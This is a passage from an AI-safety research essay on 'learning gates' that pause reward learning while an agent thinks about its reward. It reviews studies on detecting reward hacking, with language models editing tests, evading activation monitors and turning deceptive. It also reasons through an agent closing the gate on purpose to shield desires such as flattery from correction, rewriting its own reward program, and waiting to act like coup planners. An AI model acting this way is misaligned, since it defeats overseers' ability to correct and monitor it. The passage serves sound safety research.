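A second, protected calculation of the reward could supply labels without any staging. If the reward that reaches the agent differs from the protected copy, something has altered the signal, and the agent's thoughts just before that are good examples for training the detector. The comparison could also close the gate directly, without a detector. But it would miss a covered camera, because both calculations would use the same false picture.

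### Detectors that confirm themselves

A detector can go on making the same mistake indefinitely if its own output takes the place of the missing evidence. In Byrnes's model, a predictor can trigger the reaction that it is supposed to predict. Writing $d$ for its output and $y$ for the reaction it learns from, its error is

$$y - d.$$

When a spider is in view, the hardwired circuit sets $y$, and the predictor learns from the difference between $y$ and its own output $d$. When the agent is only thinking about a spider, the predictor's output produces the reaction, so $y = d$ and the error is zero, even if $d$ is wrong.

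*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* connects this to what the writer Scott Alexander called trapped priors in 2021. If the very idea of a spider alarms someone, nothing in their brain indicates that a garden spider doesn't deserve that reaction. Byrnes says the fear can persist through thousands of encounters, and that removing it may take carefully designed exposure therapy.

A reward detector could respond to things that only resemble the reward logs it was trained on. If the logs in its training sessions were columns of figures, for example, it might also respond to invoices. The gate would then suspend reward learning whenever the agent worked on an invoice, so the agent would learn how bookkeeping works but not learn to value doing it well. The error would persist because the detector is trained only during those sessions, and none of them includes an invoice.

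Engineers could find this mistake by counting how often the gate closes during each kind of work, and correct it by adding invoices to the sessions. The opposite mistake is harder to find, because if the detector fails to recognise some way of thinking about reward, the gate stays open and nothing in the records looks unusual.

### Measurements on language models

Two studies from 2026 measured how well a language model's activations reveal that it is cheating. Detecting cheating is related to detecting thoughts about reward, but it is not the same.

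In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 173,561 attempts at programming problems by Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The model could edit the tests as well as its program in some attempts, but only its program in others. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to check the final files from most attempts for shortcuts such as altered tests or copied answers. They automatically labelled the remaining attempts honest because these had failed without changing the tests. They then trained simple classifiers on Qwen's activations from when it was writing, and tested them on new problems.

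The main measure is the chance that a classifier gives a cheating attempt a higher score than an honest attempt at the same problem, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The best classifier using only activations reached 0.987. Combining activations with 22 simple features of the finished files raised this to 0.997, and the combined detector caught 99% of cheating attempts while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. It takes about 8 milliseconds to run, while the model needs about 25 to produce each word or part of a word.

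These figures are less encouraging for a learning gate than they look. A classifier that saw only the 22 file features reached 0.985, so most of the cheating was visible in the finished work, whereas a thought about reward may leave no evidence there. Activations helped more when the tests were locked, scoring 0.997 compared with 0.973 for the file features.

The instructions also permitted cheating by telling the model to pass the tests by any means necessary. For locked tests, they added that recognising the example inputs and printing the expected answers counted as success. An earlier version of the locked-test instructions, without this addition, had produced no cheating in 160 attempts. The labels used to measure accuracy also contain some errors. A human checker, helped by a language model, agreed with 97% of the labels in a sample of 305.

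The most useful result for designers of a gate is that a detector trained to recognise only successful cheating can be bad at recognising cheating in general. Jiang and colleagues also trained detectors this way, counting cheating as successful when the program passed the visible tests but failed a hidden set. On problems with editable tests, these detectors scored between 0.13 and 0.65 at recognising all cheating, successful or not. A score below 0.5 means that cheating attempts usually looked less suspicious than honest ones. In the training data, all failed attempts at cheating were labelled as innocent, and they far outnumbered successful ones. The problem was much smaller with locked tests, where cheating usually succeeded.

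Engineers would risk the same mistake if they labelled a thought as being about reward only when the reward then jumped. A gate that keeps thoughts about reward out of the eligibility trace has to act when the thought occurs, before it is clear whether the tampering will succeed. Its detector therefore has to recognise failed attempts as well as successful ones, even though no reward follows a failed attempt for the agent to learn from.

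In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) made two versions of each of three small models (Qwen, Llama and Falcon), one trained on examples of reward hacking and the other on ordinary instructions. They learned a dictionary of features, then trained classifiers to tell which version had produced a given set of activations. They then tested the classifiers on unseen versions trained on mixtures of the two kinds of data.

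Scored against GPT-4o's judgements of the finished answers, the detectors achieved F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.96 on models trained with at least some examples of hacking. F1 combines misses and false alarms in one number, and a perfect score is 1. The labels used to train the detectors are weaker than those of Jiang and colleagues because they record which version of the model wrote a text, not whether the text contains a hack. The detectors may therefore have partly learned other differences between the two sets of training data, such as style.

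Wilhelm and colleagues also found that the signal's timing depends on the model. In Llama it was strongest early in the written reasoning and then faded, while in Qwen it grew towards the end. If a gate's detector ran only when the reward arrived, there might be little signal left to detect in a model like Llama.

Neither study tried to detect thoughts about reward. A model can copy expected answers into a program without thinking about its grader, and it can think about its grader while working honestly. Azarbal and colleagues used honest programs for training, which a detector of cheating should ignore, but a detector of thoughts about the grader should flag much of the reasoning that came with them.

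### Detectors in an agent that keeps learning

A detector for a brain-like agent has to keep working while the agent changes. Jiang and colleagues tested this on a small scale by continuing to train Qwen with reinforcement learning, using their activation-based detector to penalise cheating. Without a penalty, 82 to 91% of the solutions that passed the visible tests involved cheating. With a strong penalty, this fell to 1 to 5%, and the detector remained accurate.

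A detector based only on the words in the files did much worse. The model stopped writing most of its comments, and within 240 training steps the detector's score on passing solutions fell from 0.96 to 0.14. Cheating rose again to 46% of passing solutions in training. An activation-based detector not used in this training still flagged 96% of the shortcuts.

A learning gate would put less pressure on the agent than a penalty, because it doesn't push the agent away from detected thoughts and towards those the detector misses. But undetected thoughts can still gain value under a gate, so over time they may become more attractive than detected ones.

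These results provide little evidence about the long run. The reinforcement learning lasted at most 360 steps and adjusted a small set of added weights in a model that had already formed its concepts. The models that Wilhelm and colleagues tested also differed only by a round of fine-tuning. A brain-like agent, by contrast, would keep forming new concepts for as long as it ran.

Suppose such an agent begins with a single vague concept of "my score", and engineers train a detector to recognise it. Later the agent studies its own hardware and replaces that concept with separate ones for the scoring program, the memory that holds the result and the process that copies it. The detector would then miss thoughts it was designed to catch, and reward learning would continue during them. Byrnes raises a similar possibility for desires. An agent might replace a confused concept it had learned to value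 with new ones that start out neutral, and so become indifferent to what it used to care about.

Engineers could keep training the detector as the agent's concepts change, but this brings a different risk. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes a dilemma for any learned reaction that depends on labels. If training continues, the agent will eventually reach situations where the labels no longer mean what the engineers intended, but if it stops, the agent's concepts will change until the old lessons lose their meaning. Byrnes finds both outcomes unacceptable, but would mostly prefer to continue training if he had to choose. For a reward detector, that would mean holding new labelled sessions whenever the agent learns something important about itself.

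### What the errors would cost

Even a detector that rarely misses a thought about reward lets some value through each time it does. Suppose an agent repeatedly receives a reward of 10 from tampering while thinking only about reward. The learning rate is 0.1, the weight $w_2$ of the reward concept starts at 0, and the detector misses 5% of these thoughts at random. Each miss closes a tenth of the gap between $w_2$ and 10, so on average the gap shrinks by $0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.005$ of its size per event. After $n$ events, the expected weight is

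$$\mathbb{E}[w_2] = 10\,(1 - 0.995^n).$$

After 100 events this is about 3.9. Without a gate, $w_2$ would reach 4.1 after five events and almost exactly 10 after 100. A gate that misses at random therefore slows learning about twentyfold, but $w_2$ still eventually approaches 10.

A single agent can change much more suddenly than the average does. Its $w_2$ stays at 0 until the first miss, then jumps to 1, and reaches 1.9 with the second. If the task has a weight of 1, two misses make reward more attractive than the task. The chance of at least two misses in 100 events is about 96%. With a miss rate of 1%, like that of the combined detector for cheating, it is still about 26%. Like damping, a good detector delays this shift but does not make repeated tampering safe.

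Random false alarms do much less harm. If the gate wrongly closes during 1% of ordinary thoughts, the agent learns its task about 1% more slowly. Engineers could therefore set the detector to respond to fairly weak evidence. False alarms matter more if a person has to review them. If one thought in a thousand is about reward, a detector with 99% recall and a 1% false alarm rate produces about ten false alarms for every correct detection.

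Misses are more dangerous when they all involve the same kind of thought. Suppose that in 5 of the first 100 events the agent thinks of its reward as the green light on the server rack, and the detector misses all 5 but catches the other 95. The overall miss rate is still 5%, but the agent learns at full speed to want the green light, and after those five events the light has a weight of 4.1.

So far the result is about as bad as with random misses. But the green light is now more attractive than the task, so the agent will think about it more often, and the miss rate will rise. If the next 20 events all involve the light, its weight $w_2$ reaches 9.3. With random misses, the same 20 events would have raised its expected value only from 3.9 to 4.5.

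An average error rate can hide this kind of gap. One of the simpler detectors that Jiang and colleagues tested used only the structure of the code. It scored 0.988 when the model could edit the tests and 0.500, no better than guessing, when it couldn't. Averaged over all the problems, its score was 0.816, which looks respectable. A learning gate that relied on this detector could have stopped the model from learning to rewrite tests, but wouldn't have reliably stopped it from learning to copy the answers.

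## Experiments that stop networks from learning selected lessons

No published experiment appears to have suspended value updates because an agent was thinking about its reward. Two recent experiments address the related problem of wireheading. *Satisfied, Not Solving* found that a modest penalty for refilling their own reward was enough to get agents working on the task again. Africa and Ting conclude that, to address wireheading, systems should give agents no control over their reward signal. Both remedies change what an agent can gain by tampering, without intervening in its learning.

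Researchers have tried to keep neural networks from learning one lesson while they learn others. Some methods discard whole examples, some confine an update to one part of the network, some act on a concept inside the network, and some change the instructions so that the network learns something different from the same behaviour. Most of this work uses language models, and the unwanted lesson is usually cheating on a task, which is not the same as wanting reward.

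### Dropping flagged attempts

The closest equivalent of a hard stop is to discard any attempt that a monitor flags as cheating. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tried this with Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. The model worked on programming problems and could cheat by rewriting the function that ran the tests. It made 16 attempts at each problem, and training made the attempts with above-average reward more likely and the others less likely. This method, called GRPO, needs no learned value function because the average reward of the 16 attempts serves as the prediction.

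All ten training runs without a monitor ended in cheating. Wong and colleagues then removed attempts flagged by a monitor from the group average and from the reward-driven part of the update. Even with perfect labels, cheating returned in four of ten runs.

Cheating returned because an attempt counted as cheating only if the model rewrote the test function and also failed to solve the problem. If it rewrote the function but solved the problem, the attempt counted as correct, stayed in the training data and received full reward. Training therefore strengthened the habit of rewriting tests, which led to cheating on harder problems. A learning gate has the same weakness when a tampering agent's terminal gains value from rewards that the gate lets through.

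Realistic monitors did worse. When Wong and colleagues dropped attempts flagged by a probe on the model's activations, the model still learned to cheat in ways that the probe had missed from the start, but it did not change its activations to avoid detection. When they instead subtracted a penalty from the reward of flagged attempts, the model first learned to cheat in ways the probe missed and later changed its activations as well. This supports the idea that a gate puts less pressure on its detector than a penalty does. However, when a second language model judged the attempts, dropping flagged attempts had no advantage over penalising them.

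A penalty has one advantage, though, which some arithmetic brings out. In this task, passing the tests earned 3 and code that compiled earned 0.5, and the penalty was 3. If a monitor catches 90% of cheating at random, cheating earns on average

$$3.5 - 0.9 \times 3 = 0.8.$$

Honest attempts succeed about 35% of the time at the point where cheating usually takes off. If the monitor wrongly penalises 10% of them, they earn

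$$0.35 \times 3 + 0.5 - 0.1 \times 3 = 1.25,$$

so honesty pays better. Simulated monitors with random errors did in fact suppress cheating better than real ones of similar accuracy. Dropping flagged attempts changes the calculation, because the 90% that the monitor catches count neither for nor against cheating, and the 10% that it misses still earn 3.5.

One remedy is to flag more answers. In a second task, the model answered patients' questions and could earn partial credit by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. Wong and colleagues combined dropping flagged answers with easier questions and a probe so sensitive that it flagged 48% of honest answers on a test set. Agreement with wrong diagnoses fell by 22.4 points compared with unmonitored training, to the level of a model trained without the loophole, while performance fell by only 1.2 points. False alarms did little harm, as one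 would expect if they mostly slow learning down. In a third task, writing biographies, the model could earn reward by inventing facts. The same combination reduced this problem by only 9 points, because the probe detected only about 30% of the inventions that appeared in training.

Dropping cheating examples works better before the model has learned to cheat. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (*Countdown-Code*, 2026) trained a model on worked examples and then applied reinforcement learning. Removing every cheating example from the first stage kept cheating near zero throughout the second, with a true reward of about 0.78. This required perfect labels, and filtering doesn't always work. Azarbal and colleagues trained a model only on honest programs and still got more cheating.

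### Confining a lesson to part of the network

Discarding an example loses whatever it could have taught. Gradient routing keeps the example but restricts which part of the network learns from it. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the method. Ordinary training calculates a gradient for each weight, which gives the direction and size of its next change. Gradient routing multiplies these gradients by a mask that depends on the example. In its simplest form,

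$$\theta_j \leftarrow \theta_j - \alpha\, m_j(x)\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_j}$$

where $L$ is the error that training tries to reduce and $m_j(x)$ says whether example $x$ may change weight $\theta_j$. This looks like the rule for a learning gate, except that each region of the network has its own gate.

Cloud and colleagues ran a reinforcement-learning test in a five-by-five grid containing a diamond, which the agent should reach, and a ghost, which it should avoid. In some episodes, the training program could not identify which one the agent had reached, and the agent could see in advance whether a square was under observation. The network had two modules, one for each destination. Training updated only the matching module when the program could identify the destination, and the whole network when it could not. After training, they ran the agent using the diamond module.

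An agent penalized for observed visits to the ghost learned to avoid the ghost when observed and seek it out when unobserved. An agent trained only on labelled episodes failed to learn the task. When labels were available 5% of the time, the routed agent did about as well as the other agents did with six times as many labels.

They also tried to make a small language model unable to write about forests. They routed what it learned from labelled forest stories to extra neurons, then deleted those neurons. When some forest stories lacked labels, this removed more of the skill than retraining from scratch without the labelled stories did, and the difference persisted after the models saw 64 forest stories again. But the routed model also became worse at other stories, in proportion to how much data they routed.

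Cloud and colleagues attribute the success with partial labels to what they call absorption. The extra neurons learn from labelled stories and then also respond to unlabelled ones. This reduces the prediction error on the unlabelled stories, so the rest of the network has less to learn from them. Absorption resembles the blocking effect in animals.

In a larger test, on a model with 700 million parameters, the separation was messy. Cloud and colleagues routed learning from 20 words and word fragments related to virology into a small region of the model, then deleted that region. Prediction loss rose by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary text, so the deletion did at least as much damage to the abilities they wanted to keep. After they briefly retrained the model on ordinary text and tried to restore its virology knowledge with two examples, the remaining increase was 0.18 on virology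 text and 0.03 on ordinary text.

Later studies disagree about how much the method harms performance. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), report that it balances forgetting and retention better than filtering does, though it takes some extra computing power. In a test with two languages, very little of the unlabelled material leaked into the rest of the network. By contrast, in *Memorization Sinks* (2025), sending repeated text to one set of neurons and everything else to another produced a model that was worse than an ordinary one even before any deletion, and deletion did more harm as training went on. This may be partly because the strict division kept the network from using the same neurons for both kinds of text.

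Masking also doesn't remove lessons that a network has already learned. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applied it to a pretrained model to move hazardous knowledge into removable parts. Without those parts, the model still scored 68.4% on a test of that knowledge, because its original parts had retained it. Similarly, adding a learning gate to an agent that already wants reward would not remove that desire.

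### Letting the model cheat, then deleting what it learned

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes GRAFT, the closest published method to a learning gate. GRAFT is a form of gradient routing designed to counter reward hacking. It freezes a language model and adds two small sets of neurons to every layer, one to keep and one to delete later. Both sets are active while the model works on its task, and a monitor determines which set is trained on each attempt.

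Let $g(\tau)$ be 0 if the monitor flags attempt $\tau$ and 1 if it doesn't. Leaving aside details of the optimiser, the two updates are

$$\theta_{\text{keep}} \leftarrow \theta_{\text{keep}} + \alpha\, g(\tau)\, A_\tau \nabla \log \pi(\tau)$$

$$\theta_{\text{delete}} \leftarrow \theta_{\text{delete}} + \alpha\, \big(2 - g(\tau)\big)\, A_\tau \nabla \log \pi(\tau)$$

where $\pi(\tau)$ is the probability that the model makes this attempt and $A_\tau$ is how far its reward lies above or below the group average. The first rule is a hard stop. The second doubles the update on flagged attempts, so that the model as a whole learns from them as strongly as from any other. Otherwise the monitor would act as a hidden penalty, and the model might learn to evade it.

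Flagged attempts can still distort the average reward even when blocked. Suppose two attempts cheat and earn 1 each, one honest attempt earns 1, and another earns 0. The average is 0.75, so the honest attempts count as +0.25 and −0.75, and the neurons that will be kept learn mostly from failure. Ward and colleagues therefore leave flagged attempts out of the average, which becomes 0.5, so the honest attempts count as +0.5 and −0.5.

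Ward and colleagues tested GRAFT on Qwen3-8B in the Countdown-Code environment. The model had to combine given numbers to reach a target and return both its solution and the test that checked it. It could cheat by writing a test that always passes, by removing the check that it had used each number once, or by substituting an easier problem. The monitor detected only the tests that always pass. Alongside this task, they trained only the neurons to be kept in what they call an anchor environment, a set of programming problems that offered no way to cheat.

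When flagged attempts were penalised, the model stopped writing tests that always pass but removed the number check in about 26% of attempts. With GRAFT, the model used the always-passing test in up to 38% of attempts during training. Deleting the second set of neurons then cut all cheating to 1.6%, below the starting model's 4.7%. On a version where cheating was impossible, the solve rate was 16 or 19 percentage points above the starting model's, depending on which of the paper's figures is used. The routing was responsible for the lower cheating rate, since adding and deleting the neurons without it gave similar task performance but left cheating at about 22%.

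The rate may be low partly because the model never looked for other ways to cheat. It already had a method that earned full reward, and the monitor did nothing to discourage it. Dropping flagged attempts takes that method away, as would a hard learning gate. In six toy tasks with a very small model, dropping flagged attempts left the model cheating almost entirely in ways the monitor missed. In one task, which gave extra reward for words like "actually" and "indeed", a penalised model used "indeed" constantly because the monitor missed it.

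GRAFT nearly eliminated both kinds of cheating in these toy tasks, partly because Ward and colleagues also trained the neurons they planned to keep separately, penalising flagged cheating. Without that extra training, performance on the intended task fell almost to zero in two of the six tasks and below the untrained model in a third. The results also depended on what the monitor caught. In an addition task, the final model cheated about 60% of the time when the researchers reversed which words the monitor recognised. In a sorting task, the model could not tell which prompts rewarded cheating and cheated on all of them, so the other neurons had no honest attempts to learn from.

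### Removing or supplying a concept

Other methods act on a direction in the network's activations. A concept such as flattery often corresponds roughly to one direction. Researchers can estimate this direction by taking the average activation on examples that show the concept and subtracting the average on examples that don't.

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Helena Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025, removes such a direction while the network trains. If $h$ is the list of activations and $v$ the concept's direction, scaled to length 1, the network continues with

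$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v.$$

Removing the part of $h$ that points along $v$ stops it from affecting the output and stops gradients from flowing back through it. Training can still teach the same behaviour through other directions. This method is similar to the mask that locks the reward concept at neutral, and it has the same drawback that credit may go to whatever usually accompanies the concept.

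Preventative steering does the reverse and adds the unwanted direction during training. Suppose fitting the training data requires flattery at a strength of 5 and the added direction supplies 4. The weights need to learn only the remaining 1, so the model flatters at a strength of 1 once the researchers remove the direction. Runjin Chen and colleagues developed this method in 2025 using persona vectors, which are directions for traits such as sycophancy. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) describes an audit that varies the strength of the added direction from 0 to 3 and compares the results with ordinary fine-tuning. The audit also tests whether steering against one trait makes a model more willing to answer harmful requests, since a direction for one trait may overlap with others.

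In reinforcement learning, preventative steering has worked less well. Ward and colleagues computed a direction for cheating from their starting model and added it throughout training on Countdown-Code. After they removed it, the model still cheated, though less than one trained without any intervention, and it did worse on the task than the GRAFT model. The direction may have stopped matching the concept of cheating as training changed the network, but they did not test this.

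### Changing what the behaviour teaches

Inoculation prompting needs no access to activations. Researchers instruct the model to behave badly during training, then remove the instruction when the model is used. Because the model already cheats when instructed to, training puts less pressure on it to cheat by default.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, in *Inoculation Prompting: Instructing LLMs to Misbehave at Train-Time* (2025), tested the idea with training that favoured playful, brief answers, though they wanted only the playfulness. They used half of 3,372 instructions for training and half for evaluation. When they asked for brief answers during training, the model later kept almost all the playfulness and almost none of the brevity. In some cases, however, the instruction produced more of a trait than training called for, and the model ended up with less of it than it had started with.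 In the flattery example, this would be like adding a direction of strength 6 when the data call for 5, so that the weights learn −1.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that learned to cheat on programming tasks and then also became deceptive and sabotaged research. They applied the method by telling the model, in one prompt, that the training run was partly a search for weaknesses and that exploiting them was helpful. They reported that presenting cheating as acceptable prevented the wider misbehaviour, even though the model still learned to cheat. An equivalent for a brain-like agent would not stop it from tampering with its reward, but might stop one act of tampering from changing its other desires.

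However, the lesson doesn't disappear. In *Inoculation Prompting: Eliciting Traits from LLMs During Training* (2025), Tan, Woodruff and colleagues trained models on insecure code with a prompt telling them they were malicious and evil. Without that prompt, the trained models did not show the wider misbehaviour that training on such code can cause. The prompt "You are evil" easily brought it back, and even "You write insecure code" did so to some degree. The models had learned the behaviour and linked it to a particular context.

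GRAFT did better in a test of this kind. Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on recorded attempts at programming tasks, half of them cheating, with labels for only a fifth of the cheating ones. They then explicitly told the model to cheat on 99 new tasks. The model trained with GRAFT never cheated, while the untrained model and a model trained on perfectly filtered data both cheated on about 30% of the tasks. They trained each model only once, and the methods were hard to tell apart without the instruction to cheat. They also point out that a model that refuses an explicit instruction isn't necessarily better.

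They also tested the models trained on Countdown-Code with two new sets of programming problems, HumanEval and LeetCode. The table shows totals across their separate categories of cheating.

| Training on Countdown-Code | What it blocks or changes | HumanEval solved | HumanEval cheating | LeetCode cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 61% | 1% | 12% |
| No intervention | Nothing | 45% | 29% | 63% |
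| Penalty | The reward | 71% | 7% | 39% |
| Inoculation prompting | The interpretation | 61% | 6% | 25% |
| Preventative steering | A concept | 36% | 18% | 43% |
| GRAFT | A region of the network | 69% | 1% | 10% |

The penalised model learned to avoid the cheating that the monitor could recognise in Countdown-Code, but what it learned also raised its cheating on LeetCode from 12% to 39%. The comparison favours GRAFT somewhat, because its anchor environment consisted of LeetCode problems. A model trained only on that environment solved more HumanEval problems than the GRAFT model and did not cheat more. Inoculation prompting also matched GRAFT on Countdown-Code when only half of the prompts allowed cheating. *Countdown-Code* reported less favourable results for inoculation prompting. Honest performance fell early in training and only partly recovered, whereas it kept improving with penalties.

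### From batches to continual learning

These language models learn in batches, after an attempt is complete and a monitor has checked all of it, whereas a brain-like agent would have to suspend reward learning during a thought. Neither GRPO nor supervised fine-tuning gives the models a separate value function, so blocking an update keeps them from learning skills and knowledge as well as anything resembling a desire. A brain-like agent should lose less useful learning this way, if its desires really are separate from its beliefs.

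GRAFT's best results also depend on researchers deleting the neurons responsible for cheating after training ends. Until then, the model cheats freely. An agent that keeps learning while it acts in the world would tamper with its real reward during that time, and its training might never end, leaving no point at which to delete those neurons.

A separate value function might avoid this problem. Suppose the reward concept has two weights that start at zero, $w$ in a permanent store and $u$ in a temporary one. The agent calculates prediction errors from their sum but chooses plans using only $w$. With a learning rate of 0.1, flagged experiences with a reward of 10 raise only $u$, which reaches about 9 after 22 of them. If the detector misses the next one, the error is $10 - 9 = 1$, and $w$ rises by 0.1. Without the temporary store, the error would have been 10 and $w$ would have risen by 1.

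The temporary store would also learn part of the value of honest work. If the task earns 1 and both stores learn from it, each ends up with a weight of 0.5, so the agent values its task at half of what it should. Ward and colleagues suspect that something similar explains GRAFT's weaker results on some tasks, where neurons they later delete may have learned part of the useful skill. Their anchor environment counters this by training the permanent part alone, which in the example would raise the task's permanent weight to 1. To use this method, an agent would need regular periods of work in which its engineers were confident that it could not tamper. Nobody appears to have tested this.

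## How suspension can fail and what it costs

Even a perfect detector would not make a learning gate safe. A hard stop blocks all reward learning while the agent is thinking about its reward, including learning that its designers want.

### Punishment that teaches nothing

Suppose an agent values its reward concept at 0.5 and tampers with its reward. An overseer catches it and gives it a reward of −5 while it is still thinking about what it did. Without a gate, the error is −5.5. With a learning rate of 0.2, the weight falls to −0.6, so the agent now dislikes the concept. With a hard stop, the weight stays at 0.5 however often the overseer repeats the punishment.

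The agent does form the belief that punishment followed the tampering, and that belief can affect its choices through desires it already has. If it learned on other occasions to dislike reprimands, with a weight of −2, it will rate a plan that brings both reward and a reprimand at −1.5 and reject it. But it will still give undetected tampering a rating of 0.5.

Even without a gate, though, punishing tampering might teach the agent only to avoid getting caught, as Byrnes expects punishment for misleading people to do. A hard stop therefore loses less than the numbers above suggest. It loses more if the designers can penalise the thought of tampering itself, because that penalty would apply even if nobody caught the agent.

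Engineers could discourage tampering without value updates. The detector that closes the gate could also immediately lower the Steering Subsystem's verdict on the current thought by 1. The agent above would then rate thoughts about reward at −0.5 and drop them. Because the gate is closed, one lucky act of tampering could not raise the weight enough to overcome the penalty. But the agent would avoid every thought about its reward, including useful ones.

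### An agent that closes the gate on purpose

In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 10. The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes argues that an agent running on perfectly secure code could probably still influence its own desires by choosing what to think about during credit assignment. People have some indirect control of this kind. Most people can't cry at will, but Byrnes can bring on tears by imagining kittens shivering in the rain. He thinks someone could perhaps come to like a thing they hate in a similar way, by thinking the right thoughts at the right time.

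This argument seems to extend to learning gates, though he does not apply it to them. If thinking about reward stops value updates, an agent that wants to keep a desire can think about its reward whenever a correction is due.

Suppose an agent has learned to flatter its overseer and gives flattery a weight of 1. The overseer notices and starts giving a reward of −1 for each compliment. With a learning rate of 0.2, the weight would normally fall to 0.6, then 0.28, then 0.02, and become negative after the fourth rebuke. But if the agent thinks about its reward just before each rebuke, a hard stop keeps the weight at 1. When praise is coming, the agent can think about something else and let the update happen, so in effect it chooses its own training data.

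An agent with goals for the distant future could have a strong reason to protect its desires from change. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes imagines a man in the middle of a years-long campaign for nuclear disarmament who is offered a drug that would leave him blissfully at peace with the world as it is. He refuses because he would stop working on the campaign.

Byrnes considers this a very strong default but not a certainty, since many people welcome changes in their desires as they get older and think the changes make them wiser. A commenter doubted that the same would be true of agents far more intelligent than people, arguing that ordinary people don't pursue their goals hard enough to think of protecting them. The commenter added that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, had tried and failed to design a motivation without an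 incentive to protect its goals.

Byrnes's hope depends on what he calls a terrifying handoff. Early in training, the agent has bad desires but is too incompetent to interfere with its own learning. By the time it is competent enough to interfere, it should understand and endorse the way its designers correct it. A learning gate could shorten the first stage, because the agent could block learning by thinking about reward at the right moment. That takes little more than knowing about the gate, while rewriting its own code takes considerable skill.

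Something similar could happen unintentionally. If rebukes for flattery usually remind the agent of its score, but rebukes for careless work usually don't, the agent will unlearn carelessness and keep flattering. Over time, its remaining bad habits will tend to be those whose correction makes it think about reward.

The trick can also be useful, just as Byrnes's refusal to try cigarettes is, which he calls "deliberate incomplete exploration". Whether designers should welcome it in an agent depends on the desires it protects. If an intruder took over the overseer's account and began rewarding theft, designers would be glad if the agent suspended its own reward learning.

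How well the trick works depends on the type of gate. A mask blocks updates only to the reward concept, so thinking about reward does not protect flattery. A gate that controls only entry to the eligibility trace also offers little protection, because the thought of flattery is already in the trace when the rebuke arrives. The agent would also have to think about its reward while giving the compliment. A hard stop is better at keeping a tampering agent from learning to value its terminal, but an agent can use it to protect any desire.

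Engineers could check for the trick by comparing how often the gate closes before rebukes and before praise. If it closed before 60% of rebukes and 5% of praise, they would have reason to suspect it, but they couldn't be sure, since criticism may naturally remind an agent of its score.

### The button on the wall

A gate has no effect on desires that form while the agent is thinking about something other than reward. Byrnes's agent with the red button is an example. *Reward button alignment*, another of his essays, compares the first few presses to doses of an addictive drug that leave the agent wanting more. In Byrnes's view, this craving is no more a desire to wirehead than hunger is, although eating when hungry also brings reward.

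The programmers might offer to press the reward button in exchange for work. But the agent could seize the button or, as Byrnes warns, torture people until they press it. A gate that suspends learning only when the agent thinks about the reward signal would let learning continue throughout.

Engineers could extend the detector to cover the button, but every reward this agent gets comes from a button press. The agent would probably be thinking about the button most of the time when a reward arrived, so the gate would block nearly all of its value learning.

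Many real examples of specification gaming are less sinister and have even less to do with thoughts about reward. A boat in a racing game collected points by circling while on fire, and a program playing Tetris avoided losing by pausing the game indefinitely. Programmers usually respond by changing the reward function or the environment and training the agent again. Byrnes expects this method to keep working until agents can foresee the change and plan around it, for instance by hiding that anything has gone wrong.

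A narrow gate could be worth having even though it allows a great deal of specification gaming, because a desire for the button is easier to correct than a desire for reward. If the programmers disconnect the button while they still control it, the agent will find that presses no longer bring reward. Its desire for the button will then fade, because the gate allows learning while the agent thinks about the button. An agent that wants reward itself would also lose interest in the button, but it would look for another source of reward.

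### Tampering for the first time

The gate can limit what an agent learns from tampering, but it can't stop a plan to tamper from looking attractive beforehand. The value function estimates the value of a new plan by comparing parts of it with thoughts it has already learned to evaluate. According to Byrnes, this method is unreliable for some new ideas, including the idea of hacking into one's own reward signal.

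For example, an agent that maintains software might value finishing its work at 1, repairing faulty code at 0.6, and acting without permission at −0.3. Engineers have locked its reward concept at 0. The program that calculates its reward then crashes and holds up its work. The agent can wait for an engineer, which it rates at 0.9 because of the delay, or rewrite the program itself, which it rates at $1 + 0.6 - 0.3 = 1.3$. It therefore tampers with its reward system by rewriting the program, even though the gate has worked and kept the reward concept at 0.

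An agent might also change its reward function to protect its other desires. If it expects future rewards to make it care less about its current project, it can rewrite the function to reward the project. Locking the reward concept at 0 doesn't remove this motive, which is different from wanting more reward. Methods that change how the agent plans, such as having it judge future changes by its current reward function, address the decision to rewrite more directly, though they have their own problems.

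After a successful edit, a gate may not even protect the agent's later desires, because the gate works only if rewards are trustworthy when the agent is thinking about other things. Suppose the rewritten function gives a reward of 10 at every moment. The gate is closed while the agent thinks about the edit, but it opens when the agent goes to check a routine status page. At a learning rate of 0.2, a single update then raises the value of checking the page from 0 to 2, twice the value of finishing its work.

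Closing the gate whenever the reward differs from a protected copy would prevent this, unless the agent corrupted both in the same way.

The gate is most useful when the first act of tampering is accidental or minor, because it keeps the agent from learning to repeat it. This is likely to matter most in a young agent that explores clumsily. A more capable agent may not make a minor first attempt. Byrnes compares such an agent to people planning a coup, who tend to wait until they are reasonably confident of success. If the first attempt gives the agent control of its own hardware, what the gate would have done afterwards no longer matters much.

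### Desires that depend on the order of events

Byrnes distinguishes specification gaming, in which value updates make an agent's desires worse, from goal misgeneralisation, in which desires go wrong because the necessary updates never happen. Suspending updates reduces the first problem but risks the second, which he also calls under-sculpting.

Under-sculpting can cause path-dependence, meaning that what an agent ends up wanting depends on the order in which it learned things. Suppose two identical agents do the same task for a reward of 1, with a learning rate of 0.2. The engineers explain the reward system to one agent after 20 attempts and to the other after three. From then on, each agent always thinks about its reward as it works, so a hard stop blocks all further updates. The first agent's value for the task stays at 0.99, and the second's stays at 0.49. Without a gate, the values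 each agent placed on the task and on its reward would have reached a total of 1, although the second agent would have come to value reward at about 0.26.

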